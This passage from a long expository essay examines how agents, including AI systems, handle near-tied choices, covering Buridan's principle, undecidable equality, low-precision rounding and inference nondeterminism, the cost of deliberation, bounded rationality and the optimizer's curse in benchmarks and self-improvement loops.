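These margins guarantee a prediction even if the agent has the beliefs that make it hardest to predict. An observer who is willing to be wrong sometimes, or who knows more about the agent's beliefs, can use a smaller margin. Bellot and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens if the agent's beliefs about the familiar setting are only roughly right, or if it pursues something merely correlated with the utility that the observer measures. In either case, the observer needs a larger margin. If the agent's choices are noisy, no margin makes a prediction certain.

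The patient's treatment plans are only 0.003 apart. An observer who wanted a guarantee for two options that close would need more than 99.7% of the new cases to match conditions already seen, even if the agent could detect any difference, however small.

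## What more computation can and cannot settle

Bellot and colleagues' margins limit what an observer can predict about an agent. The agent faces other limits when it compares its own options. Some of these would shrink if it ran faster, searched deeper or kept more digits, but others would remain however powerful it became. For example, no agent can guarantee that it will settle every close choice within a fixed time.

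### Buridan's Principle

In the problem of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) turns this story into a proof that no mechanism can always make a discrete decision about a continuous quantity within a bounded time.

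The proof puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and starts the donkey at position *x* between them. Let A(*x*) be its position after some fixed time *t*. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If the donkey obeys continuous physical laws, a tiny change in *x* makes only a tiny change in A(*x*), so A(*x*) can't jump from 0 to 1. The donkey is therefore still between the bales at time *t* for a range of starting points. This is true for any *t*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

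The same argument applies to an agent that has to pick the option with the higher utility, if its estimate of the difference in utility can take any value. When the difference is close enough to zero, the agent will still be undecided at the deadline. The proof holds however the agent decides, so greater intelligence doesn't help.

A default rule, the usual suggestion for avoiding indecision, can itself lead to indecision. If a driver at a railway crossing is supposed to stop whenever she can't decide whether she has time to cross, she has to decide whether she can decide, and she may get stuck on that instead. Lamport's note mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by a coin toss. Lawyers would presumably then argue over whether the vote was close enough for a toss.

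Adding noise doesn't guarantee a decision by the deadline either. Random vibrations will knock a ball off a knife edge, so nobody can starve the donkey on purpose. But if the ball lands in a random place, vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. The problem goes away if the chooser can mix the options or drop the deadline. Someone torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, and a driver who sees a tree ahead can stop the car and then take as long as she likes to choose a side.

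Engineers take a more practical approach and wait a little longer. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time. Suppose a circuit multiplies any imbalance between two options by ten every nanosecond and settles when the imbalance reaches 1 in either direction. If the initial imbalance is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the chance that the circuit is still undecided after *t* nanoseconds is 10^(−*t*), or one in a billion after nine. Each further digit of precision takes one more nanosecond, whereas with noisy comparisons it requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

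A close decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. Lamport says a cleverly designed test can delay a circuit for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond, and he thinks such delays probably made some early computers fail once or twice a week. He also concedes that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time, and that he has no general proof that Buridan's principle holds in quantum mechanics.

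In 2022, a philosopher extended the argument to human decisions in general and concluded that nobody is ever certain to decide in time. This could matter for blame, since a person who failed to act may have run out of time to decide. But the proof doesn't establish how often that happens, and if it is very rare, it would excuse few people.

### When a digital agent meets the problem

A program that compares two numbers in memory avoids the problem, because its inputs are discrete. Each bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer never reads it while it is changing. The comparison takes a fixed number of steps even if the numbers are equal.

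The problem arises when a computer takes input from the outside world. A device such as a keyboard can send a signal at any time, including just as the computer checks for one. If 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1, the computer may check the wire when it is at 2.5 volts, which some circuits will read as 0 and others as 1. Converting analogue input such as video into numbers causes the same problem. Modern computers allow enough extra time to make this kind of failure much rarer than other kinds.

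An AI system that already has its utilities in memory won't freeze over a close choice, and a robot reading a sensor almost never will. Buridan's Principle limits how quickly an agent can guarantee a choice, not how accurate the choice is or how finely the agent can compare options. For example, a computer can handle a keystroke now or one instruction later, as long as it does one or the other.

### Equality that no program can check

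Sometimes an agent has only a procedure for calculating a utility, such as adding up an endless series of future benefits. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired precision. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace this idea to Émile Borel, who saw in 1912 that it would be a problem to tell whether two such numbers are equal. Calculating two computable numbers precisely enough will eventually reveal any difference between them. But if they are equal, their approximations will keep agreeing, and no amount of agreement rules out a smaller difference.

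Suppose option B has a utility of exactly 1/2. Option A has a utility of 1/2 + 2^(−*n*) if a certain program halts at step *n*, and 1/2 if it never halts. An agent can calculate A's utility to within 2^(−*k*) by running the program for *k* steps. If the program has halted by then, the agent knows the exact value. If not, 1/2 is close enough, because halting later would add less than 2^(−*k*). But A and B are equal only if the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

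A capable agent could settle many individual cases. If the program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, a proof that no such number exists would show that A and B are equal. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, will settle more of these cases, but no algorithm settles them all. The problem may even affect numbers written with ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and trigonometric functions. According to *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), no one knew whether a general test of equality exists for those numbers.

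Even the first digit of a utility can be impossible to compute. Suppose the utility is 1/2 − 2^(−*n*) if the program halts at an odd step *n*, and 1/2 + 2^(−*n*) if it halts at an even one. Its first binary digit is then 0 if the program halts at an odd step and 1 if it halts at an even one. Similarly, an agent could know a utility to within a billionth and be unable to say whether it begins 7.2 or 7.3. Turing got around this by describing numbers with overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. A number at the edge of one interval then lies well inside another.

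### Settling for a tolerance

Undecidable equality does an agent very little harm in practice. If the program is still running after 40 steps, A and B differ by less than a trillionth, and few agents would care which one they got.

Suppose the agent only wants to know whether A is better than B, up to a tolerance δ. It calculates A's utility minus B's with an error below δ/2. If the result is above δ/2, the real difference must be above zero, so the agent correctly reports that A is better. Otherwise the real difference must be below δ, so the agent correctly reports that A isn't better by more than δ. When the real difference is between 0 and δ, both reports are correct and the agent can give either.

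Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, proved that a method of this kind works, and always finishes, for any statement about computable functions whose variables all have bounded ranges. But the problem is NP-complete even for fairly simple statements with exponentials and sines, so the worst cases may take far too long.

The method depends on the overlap between the two reports. A rule that declared a tie whenever two utilities were within 0.01 of each other would have the same difficulty at a difference of exactly 0.01, like the coin toss for close elections. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) explains why. Every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, so it can't jump from "equal" to "unequal". The tolerant method can jump because its answer also depends on which approximations of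 the numbers it uses.

Being happy with either bale of hay doesn't guarantee that Buridan's donkey will choose one before it starves. A computer faces the same problem, because it has to convert a continuous signal into digits before any program can run, and that conversion is itself a discrete decision.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that allowing a small error also makes it easier to compute what an idealised agent that plans far ahead should do. If the agent already knows how its environment works, and the environment is computable, an algorithm can find a policy within any chosen distance of the best. For the exactly best policy, they could guarantee only a program whose answers eventually become right, without any sign of when that has happened. They say that checking for exact ties "seems like a waste of resources". AIXI itself has to learn about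 its environment by weighing every computable hypothesis, and for some versions no algorithm can find even a nearly best policy.

### Close scores that become ties

Real systems store numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes equality easy to check but can round different numbers to the same value. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits give 128 steps between 1 and 2 and another 128 between 2 and 4, so the steps get wider as the numbers grow.

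| Range | Gap between neighbouring values | Two scores 0.03 apart | Values in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/128 | 1.31 and 1.34 | 1.3125 and 1.34375 |
| 4 to 8 | 1/32 | 7.31 and 7.34 | 7.3125 and 7.34375 |
| 8 to 16 | 1/16 | 8.31 and 8.34 | 8.3125 and 8.3125 |

The patient's two scores just stay apart. If she had rated both plans one point higher, they would have tied.

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured how such ties affect models that rank documents for a search query. For one query, a small Qwen model scored five documents at exactly 1 and another 19 at 0.996, the next value down in bfloat16. They then kept the model in bfloat16 but used 32 bits for the last step, which turns its raw scores into values between 0 and 1. The top five scores then ranged from 0.99948 to 0.99914.

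The recovered digits were informative. Yang and colleagues scored the rankings for 717 queries out of 100, with higher scores for putting relevant documents near the top. In bfloat16, the Qwen model would average 68.4 if ties were broken at random. It averaged 73.4 with the last step in 32 bits and 73.5 with everything in 32 bits. Tie-breaking also mattered a lot, since the best and worst orderings of tied documents differed by 25.6 points on average. The usual practice is to leave tied documents in the order of the dataset, which apparently tended to list relevant ones first. That gave the Qwen model 75.0 and put it ahead of a rival that beat it in full 32-bit arithmetic.

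Ties can also come from the answer format. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares 21 automatic judges of research ideas. Language models that could give only whole-number ratings often tied in more than 40% of comparisons, while the paper's own models, which give decimals, tied in about 1%. Like Sun and colleagues' 228 levels, the extra values may not be informative.

### The same question, a different answer

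Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum, 0.0043, is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number bfloat16 can represent, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If each is added to 1 separately, both are lost to rounding and the total is 1.

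A language model does billions of such additions, and the hardware may group them differently from one run to the next. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always picked the most probable next token, so with exact arithmetic the settings would have made no difference. One small reasoning model's answers diverged on over 90% of a set of maths problems in the 16-bit format bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32 bits.

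The answers start to diverge where two tokens are nearly tied, and can differ considerably from there. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 settings.

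Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs to changes in batch size. Engineers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The batch size depends on how many other people are using the system, which no single user can see or control. When the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

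Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other requests and compared the token probabilities. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but roughly 1% varied by five percentage points. The large changes were in probabilities between about 20% and 80%. This is because an error of *d* in the log-odds changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, which is 0.25*d* at 50% and 0.01*d* at 99%.

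Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models with 270 million and 12 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't seem to prevent it, at least within that range. If a hospital's model gives "urgent" a probability of 63.7%, the last digit may depend on who else is using the server. Fixing the order of addition would make the digit repeatable but not necessarily correct.

Using more bits increases numerical precision with relatively little extra computation. Compared with bfloat16, 32-bit arithmetic adds 16 bits of precision, or nearly five decimal places, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes twice the memory and time. Reducing random noise by the same factor through averaging would take about four billion times as many runs. Yuan and colleagues also propose storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than running everything in 32.

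### What gives way to computing power

More computation also reduces the effect of noise in an agent's own judgements, though much more slowly than it reduces rounding error. An AI system as noisy as the patient would need about 12,600 comparisons to separate her two plans. At one second each, 1,000 copies working in parallel would finish in about 13 seconds. Better training could also make each judgement less noisy, and if errors are independent, halving the noise cuts the number of comparisons needed by three quarters. But copies of one model probably share many of their errors.

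An agent may also misjudge an option because it hasn't looked far enough ahead. Leike and Hutter point out that unlimited computation would make chess trivial, since a program could search every possible game. On real computers, brute-force search improves slowly with speed. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. Optimists reply that a capable agent knows which moves to ignore, as good chess players do.

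Deeper search doesn't always make comparisons finer. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A program that scores one move at 0.34 and another at 0.31 may be comparing two draws, and unlimited computation would then score them as exactly equal. The original scores might still help against an opponent who makes mistakes, but then they measure something about the opponent as well as the position.

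More computation is less able to make up for missing evidence. If the surgeon's untried operation has a true success rate of about 70%, it takes roughly 2,100 operations to estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, and 210,000 for a tenth of a point. Faster thinking doesn't supply more patients, but clinical results aren't the only evidence. A more capable agent might work out a lot from anatomy and similar operations, and it could design trials that yield more information per patient. It is unclear how much this would improve the estimate, but at some point the agent will have extracted all the information in its evidence.

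Even an ideal learner can't avoid errors caused by chance. Leike and Hutter describe Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis. If a predictor who knows the true probabilities makes *E* errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most *E* plus an amount that grows like √*E*. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time, independently of everything observable. The informed predictor always predicts that it won't happen, and is wrong about 3,000 times in 10,000. The square root of 3,000 is about 55, so the ideal learner makes at most a modest multiple of 55 extra errors. It soon predicts about as well as the informed predictor, but it can't avoid the roughly 3,000 errors that come from chance.

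In chaotic systems, small errors grow. According to *The physical Church thesis and the sensitivity to initial conditions* (2023), an agent that wants a result to a certain accuracy must first work out how accurate its input has to be. If errors double every day, a forecast for day 30 that is accurate to 0.01 needs a starting measurement accurate to about one hundred-billionth. The calculation may be easy, but measuring that precisely may be impossible, and instruments ten times better would extend the forecast by only 3.3 days. The optimist's best reply is that agents rarely need such forecasts because they can adjust as they go, as a pilot corrects the plane's course without predicting every gust an hour ahead. This reply doesn't cover choices that can't be revised later, such as an irreversible operation.

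More computing power helps least when the objective itself is vague. If the patient has no fixed rate for trading years of life against freedom, even a perfect prediction of both plans' effects won't supply one. Calculating what she would prefer after long reflection would settle the question only if every reasonable way of reflecting led her to the same answer. If she would choose the operation after talking to her surgeon first, but the drugs after talking to her daughter first, the agent has to choose between those answers, and the precise values it reports will reflect its own choice.

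A better reply is that knowing more about the options can make the vagueness irrelevant. Suppose the agent discovers that the drugs would add as many years to the patient's life as the operation. The drugs also leave her free to travel, so she can choose them without deciding how many years that freedom is worth.

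## When a small difference is worth resolving

More evidence or computation can sometimes settle a close choice, but an agent also has to consider whether settling it is worth the effort. The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that as options get closer in value, choosing between them gets harder but matters less. Marvin Minsky named this Fredkin's paradox in *Fashion and Style*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). An agent that works on every choice until it is sure will spend most of its effort on the choices where it has least to gain.

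### What a close comparison costs

Suppose the noise in each judgement is 1 and each comparison uses up 0.001 of value, both in the same units as the options' values. An agent that picks at random gets the worse option half the time, so on average it loses half the difference in value between the options. The table compares this loss with the value used up by making enough comparisons for the majority to be right about 95% of the time.

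| Difference in value | Average loss from a random choice | Comparisons needed | Cost of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 7 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 850 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 85,000 | 85 |

Each time the difference shrinks tenfold, so does the loss, but resolving the difference takes a hundred times as much effort. At a difference of 1, the agent uses effort worth 0.007 to reduce the loss by about 0.44. At a difference of 0.01, it would use effort worth 85 to reduce the loss by less than 0.005.

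Accepting less certainty doesn't make the closest pairs worth comparing. At a difference of 0.01, a single comparison raises the chance of picking the better option from 50% to 50.28%. The expected gain is about 0.00003, far less than the 0.001 lost by making the comparison. With these numbers, even the first comparison is worthwhile only if the options differ by more than about 0.06, and later comparisons add less than the first.

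A small difference on a scale can still be worth the time it takes to resolve. The patient's two treatment plans differ by 0.003 on a scale from death to full health, so choosing at random loses 0.0015 on average. If full health would give her another 40 years, that loss is equivalent to about 22 days of life. The 12,600 comparisons she would need take 35 hours at ten seconds each, which seems worthwhile if they show her which plan is better. They might not, because her errors probably aren't independent.

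### How people spend their time

Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, timed 712 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each person made 27 choices and had a one-in-six chance of receiving the outcome of one of them. People took longer when the two options were closer in value to them, allowing for the delay. Differences in value explained 54% of the variation in average decision time across choices.

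Chabris and colleagues think people were using their time sensibly. More thought has a good chance of changing someone's choice if her estimates of two options are close, and probably won't change it if one option is far ahead. This is a good argument when she doesn't yet know how far apart the options are. But if she already knows that the difference is tiny, changing her choice gains her almost nothing.

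The stakes in the experiment were also low. Each choice had a 1 in 162 chance of determining the payment, so a one-dollar mistake cost about 0.6 cents on average. For someone who values her time at $15 an hour, that is worth a second and a half of thought.

In *Irrational Time Allocation in Decision-Making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that subjects spent too much time on problems where the options had similar rewards, and didn't respond to incentives to spend it where the rewards differed more. They used their time better when the experimenters cut off decisions that took too long.

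*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows how the best stopping rule depends on what the agent already knows. The agent receives a steady stream of noisy evidence and loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time. If she knows how far apart the options are but not which is better, she should wait until the evidence for one of them reaches a fixed level, however long that takes. She already knows that the options differ, so evidence that stays balanced can only be due to noise.

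If she doesn't know the size of the difference, evidence that stays balanced suggests a near-tie. The lead that she should require before stopping therefore shrinks over time, to approximately

*k*(*t*) = 1/(2*cα*²(1/*σ*² + *t*/*α*²)²),

where *c* is the cost per unit of time, *α* is the noise in the evidence and *σ* is her initial uncertainty about each option's value. With *c* = 0.05 and the other two set to 1, she should stop after one unit of time if one option leads by 2.5. After three units a lead of 0.6 is enough, and after nine a lead of 0.1.

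If an agent follows this rule and her initial beliefs are right, her quick decisions are on average more accurate than her slow ones. People show the same pattern in many choice experiments. The rule also explains why someone might reasonably spend longer choosing between two flats than between two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same. She expects flats to vary more in value, so a close first impression is weaker evidence that the two flats are nearly equal.

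But Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any pattern of stopping times is optimal under some assumption about how the penalty for taking longer changes during a decision. Response times alone therefore can't show that people use their time well. Oud and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it varied how long people could take and measured whether they did better.

### Choosing with limited resources

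The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time should look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level in advance and takes the first option that reaches it. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inspecting each one takes time worth 0.02. The best aspiration level is 0.8. An agent that already has an option worth 0.8 has a 20% chance of finding a better one on its next inspection, and a better one would be an improvement of 0.1 on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.02, which equals the value of the time spent. This agent inspects five options on average and ends up with one worth about 0.9. It never compares the options with each other, so it spends no time deciding between close ones.

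In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) note that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that this left the rest of the agent's design fixed. They wanted a more general standard. Perfect rationality, which means taking the best action at every moment, is impossible for most real problems because calculation takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the best move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore ask which program does best on a given machine in a given environment, and call that program bounded-optimal. It may pick the worse of two moves in a close position if the time saved is worth more later in the game.

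Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a limited agent with a formula. The agent begins with default probabilities *Q* for its options and changes them to new probabilities *P* by deliberating. It chooses *P* to maximise

Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/*β*) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far *P* has moved from the default, and 1/*β* is the price of each unit of that movement. The solution is to multiply each option's default probability by e^(*βU*) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent has two options, starts with even odds and values A above B by Δ, this gives

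P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*Δ)).

This is the Bradley-Terry rule for noisy choices, but the errors now arise because the agent limits how much information it uses. Its working resolution is 1/*β*. The agent picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap between the options is 1/*β*, 95% when it is 3/*β* and 52.5% when it is 0.1/*β*. It approaches perfect choice as *β* grows and keeps its default as *β* falls to zero.

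An agent's default can affect its choice more than the difference in utility between the options. If the agent starts with a 90% chance of choosing B, A's utility has to exceed B's by 2.2/*β* before the agent chooses A even half the time.

This agent avoids Fredkin's paradox. With *β* = 10 and even odds, it gives up 0.011 in utility for information when the gap is 0.1, and only about 0.0001 when the gap is 0.01. The people in Chabris and colleagues' study did the opposite and spent more time on closer pairs. The formula assumes that a unit of information takes the same effort to get whatever the gap. Noisy judgements make close pairs much harder to resolve, so the agent should put even less effort into near-ties than the formula implies.

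### Deciding how long to decide

An agent could try to maximise utility minus a penalty for the thinking each decision takes. But finding this maximum also takes thought, which the agent would have to penalise too. Ortega and colleagues object that this process never ends, and that the problem usually gets harder at each level.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by choosing a program instead of optimising each deliberation separately. The designer does the hard calculation once, and the agent then runs the program without working out whether it is the best one for each case.

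For example, suppose the options differ in utility by 1 in half of an agent's choices and by 0.01 in the other half, and the agent can't tell beforehand which kind it faces. Each comparison it makes lowers its utility by 0.001. If it always makes seven comparisons, it loses about 0.04 per choice on average, including the losses from mistakes. It would lose about 0.25 by choosing at random, and more than 42 by insisting on 95% reliability every time, almost all of it from comparing the close pairs. The fixed policy does well even though the agent never calculates how long to deliberate.

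Finding the best policy may be harder than making any single choice, but the agent only needs a good one, and the effort of finding it is spread over every choice that uses it. A more serious problem is that the environment can change. The rule of making seven comparisons would work very badly if each comparison carried a penalty of 1.

Ortega and colleagues instead describe an agent that works on the problem until something interrupts it, without knowing when that will happen. An outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and effort, although the agent never calculated one. This removes the regress from the agent's reasoning, but the designer still has to decide when to interrupt it. A time limit is the obvious choice and works in practice, although no mechanism can guarantee a decision by a deadline for every continuous input.

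*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that language models that reason at length also continue far beyond the point where the correct answer can first be recovered from their reasoning. Among models that work with images as well as text, the one that had learned to match its effort to the difficulty of a question wasted about five steps on average, compared with 15 for the most wasteful model. Some of this waste can be recognized only in hindsight, because a model that has just reached the right answer may still have good reason to check it.

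### Why rough answers are often good enough

Small errors often matter little because payoffs are nearly flat around the best option. Suppose the payoff from a setting is 1 − *x*², where *x* is its distance from the best setting. An error of 0.1 lowers the payoff by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore recovers 99% of the loss, and a third digit of precision would add less than 0.0001.

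The psychologist Robyn Dawes found something similar with formulas that add up several predictors to predict outcomes such as graduate students' grades. Researchers normally choose the weights that best fit past data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes presented evidence that formulas with much cruder weights still predict better than experts' intuition, and that weighting all the predictors equally works well. He also discussed using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry. *Robustness of equal weights* (2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as one with fitted weights.

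One of Dawes's formulas subtracted the number of times a couple argued from the number of times they had sex. According to *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026), 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and later small studies reached the same conclusion. The formula ignores how bad the arguments were and almost everything else about the relationship.

Equal weights work best when the predictors are positively correlated. Suppose the right weights for two equally variable predictors are 2 and 1. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.98 with the correctly weighted one. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the scores is still 0.95. But if the predictors have a correlation of −0.8, so that an option that is good on one is usually bad on the other, it falls to 0.71.

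So the patient can take only limited comfort from Dawes's results. If the operation gives her more years and the drugs give her more freedom, the better choice depends on how much weight she gives to each. Crude weights are much safer for rejecting a plan that is poor in nearly every respect.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent estimates the values of 100 equally good options, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. It can't make a bad choice, but its highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 2.5 on average, because that estimate has the largest upward error.

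Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that the overestimate for equally good options is the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. That maximum is 0.85 for three options, 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Considering more options therefore makes the winner's estimate less trustworthy, even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

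The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these figures for the overestimate with three options and errors of standard deviation 1. They replace the original article's figures, which came from a faulty simulation and were mostly too low.

| True gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
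| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

In his post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. This is true of the choice among the 100 equal options. But the estimate does harm when the agent uses it for something else, such as deciding whether to act at all. If every option is worth 0 and costs 1 to carry out, the agent will expect a profit of 1.5 and lose 1.

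The curse can also lead to the wrong choice if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose experience suggests that options like these have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The usual Bayesian correction multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of its error. That reduces A to 0.6 and B to 1.6, so B has the higher expected value. If all the errors were equally large, the correction would shrink the estimates without changing their order.

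For example, *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot of the rankings of 173 AI models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%. By repeatedly ranking the models on smaller samples of tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They put 13 models in a single leading tier because the tasks couldn't reliably separate them.

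An AI system that selects changes to itself can have the same problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small test. When the same 16 test items were used throughout, the final score overstated accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Larger tests led to bigger real improvements on one task but not on another, so the inflated scores didn't always mean worse choices.

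### When a fraction of a percentage point matters

Suppose an agent can accept a certain loss of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 150. This is worthwhile if the chance of the larger loss is above 1/150, or about 0.67%. If the chance is 0.4%, the expected loss is 0.6, so the agent should take the risk. If the agent rounds 0.4% to 1%, the expected loss appears to be 1.5, so it accepts the certain loss and is 0.4 worse off on average.

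This error adds only 0.000036 to the Brier score on average. Rounding matters here because the threshold for paying lies between the rounded number and the true one. The same change of 0.6 points would be harmless if both numbers were on the same side of the threshold. If the true chance were 0.66%, paying would still be a mistake, but it would cost only 0.01.

Rounding down can be worse. An agent that rounds a 0.4% chance of losing 10,000 to zero will refuse to pay even 1 to remove the risk, although the expected loss is 40.

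### Small errors that add up

A tiny difference can be worth resolving if the same choice comes up often enough. Spending 85 on comparisons to separate two options that differ by 0.01 isn't worthwhile for a single choice. But if the majority result is right 95% of the time, it saves 0.0045 on each use, so the total saving exceeds 85 after about 19,000 uses. A website that shows one of two designs to a million visitors therefore has a good reason to test which is slightly better, but a patient choosing an operation once doesn't have this reason.

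With enough repetition, small biases also matter more than large random errors. Suppose each choice has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 0.01 in a fixed direction. Over 100 choices, the random errors typically add up to about 10 and the bias to 1. Over 10,000 choices, each adds up to about 100. Over a million, the random errors add up to about 1,000 and the bias to 10,000.

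Arbuzov therefore suggests checking whether the same judge is involved at several points in a decision process. An interviewer who sees every applicant biases every hire in the same direction, and one who takes part in two stages brings the same bias to both. If a process has five stages and bias lowers a group's pass rate at each stage from 50% to 48%, about 18% fewer people from that group will pass all five. However, a bias that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't change their ranking, so it matters only if the process compares the scores with a fixed bar.

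### What to do about near-ties

If the options really are close and the choice is a one-off, an agent can pick at random. Ortega and colleagues note that random inspection also protects an agent from an adversary who arranges the options to exploit a fixed order. Minsky suggests making an arbitrary choice the same way as last time, which saves effort and makes the agent predictable. Predictability helps when many agents have to coordinate, as when drivers all keep to one side of the road. But a habit can also become a bias, and a company that always breaks ties in favour of the same supplier may never learn that another has improved.

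Before picking at random, the agent should check that the options' values are close, because equal scores may only mean that its scoring is too coarse. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, a random pick has an average quality of about 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best answer. A random pick among the other three would average only 0.01 below the best of those. An agent that ignores small differences should also track their total, or it may end up like Tversky's customer, who accepted one cheap extra after another.

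Keeping several options open is sensible when the agent will learn more later. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options and gaps of 0.2, the option with the highest estimate is the best one only 42% of the time, so dropping the other two immediately would discard the best option 58% of the time. A company choosing among the 13 leading models could try a few of them on its own work. But keeping options open also has drawbacks, and a patient who postpones an operation may lose more from the delay than she gains from what she learns.

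Gathering evidence is worthwhile if it could improve the choice by enough to justify the resources it takes. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds that delaying is best when noisy observations make the options hard to tell apart and waiting loses relatively little. Monkeys, bumblebees and mice also take longer to choose between options that are hard to distinguish. In the example with a loss of 150, a test that could only move the estimate between 0.3% and 0.5% would be useless, however accurate, because the agent wouldn't pay at either estimate.

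The evidence should also be new. If the agent scores its chosen option again on the tests that selected it, the new score will contain the same lucky errors. Hu and Tang found that 64 items not used in the selection were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, so a test of that size can't separate two close options, though it can correct an exaggerated claim.

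Asking a person helps most when the answer depends on something she knows and the agent doesn't. For example, a patient may be able to say how many years of life she would give up to be free to travel, and the agent can reuse her answer in later comparisons. If she has no settled answer, the agent should show her what each plan offers and let her choose, rather than invent a weight for her. But an agent that consults her about every near-tie will probably teach her to approve its suggestions without reading them, so it should save its questions for choices where a mistake would be serious.
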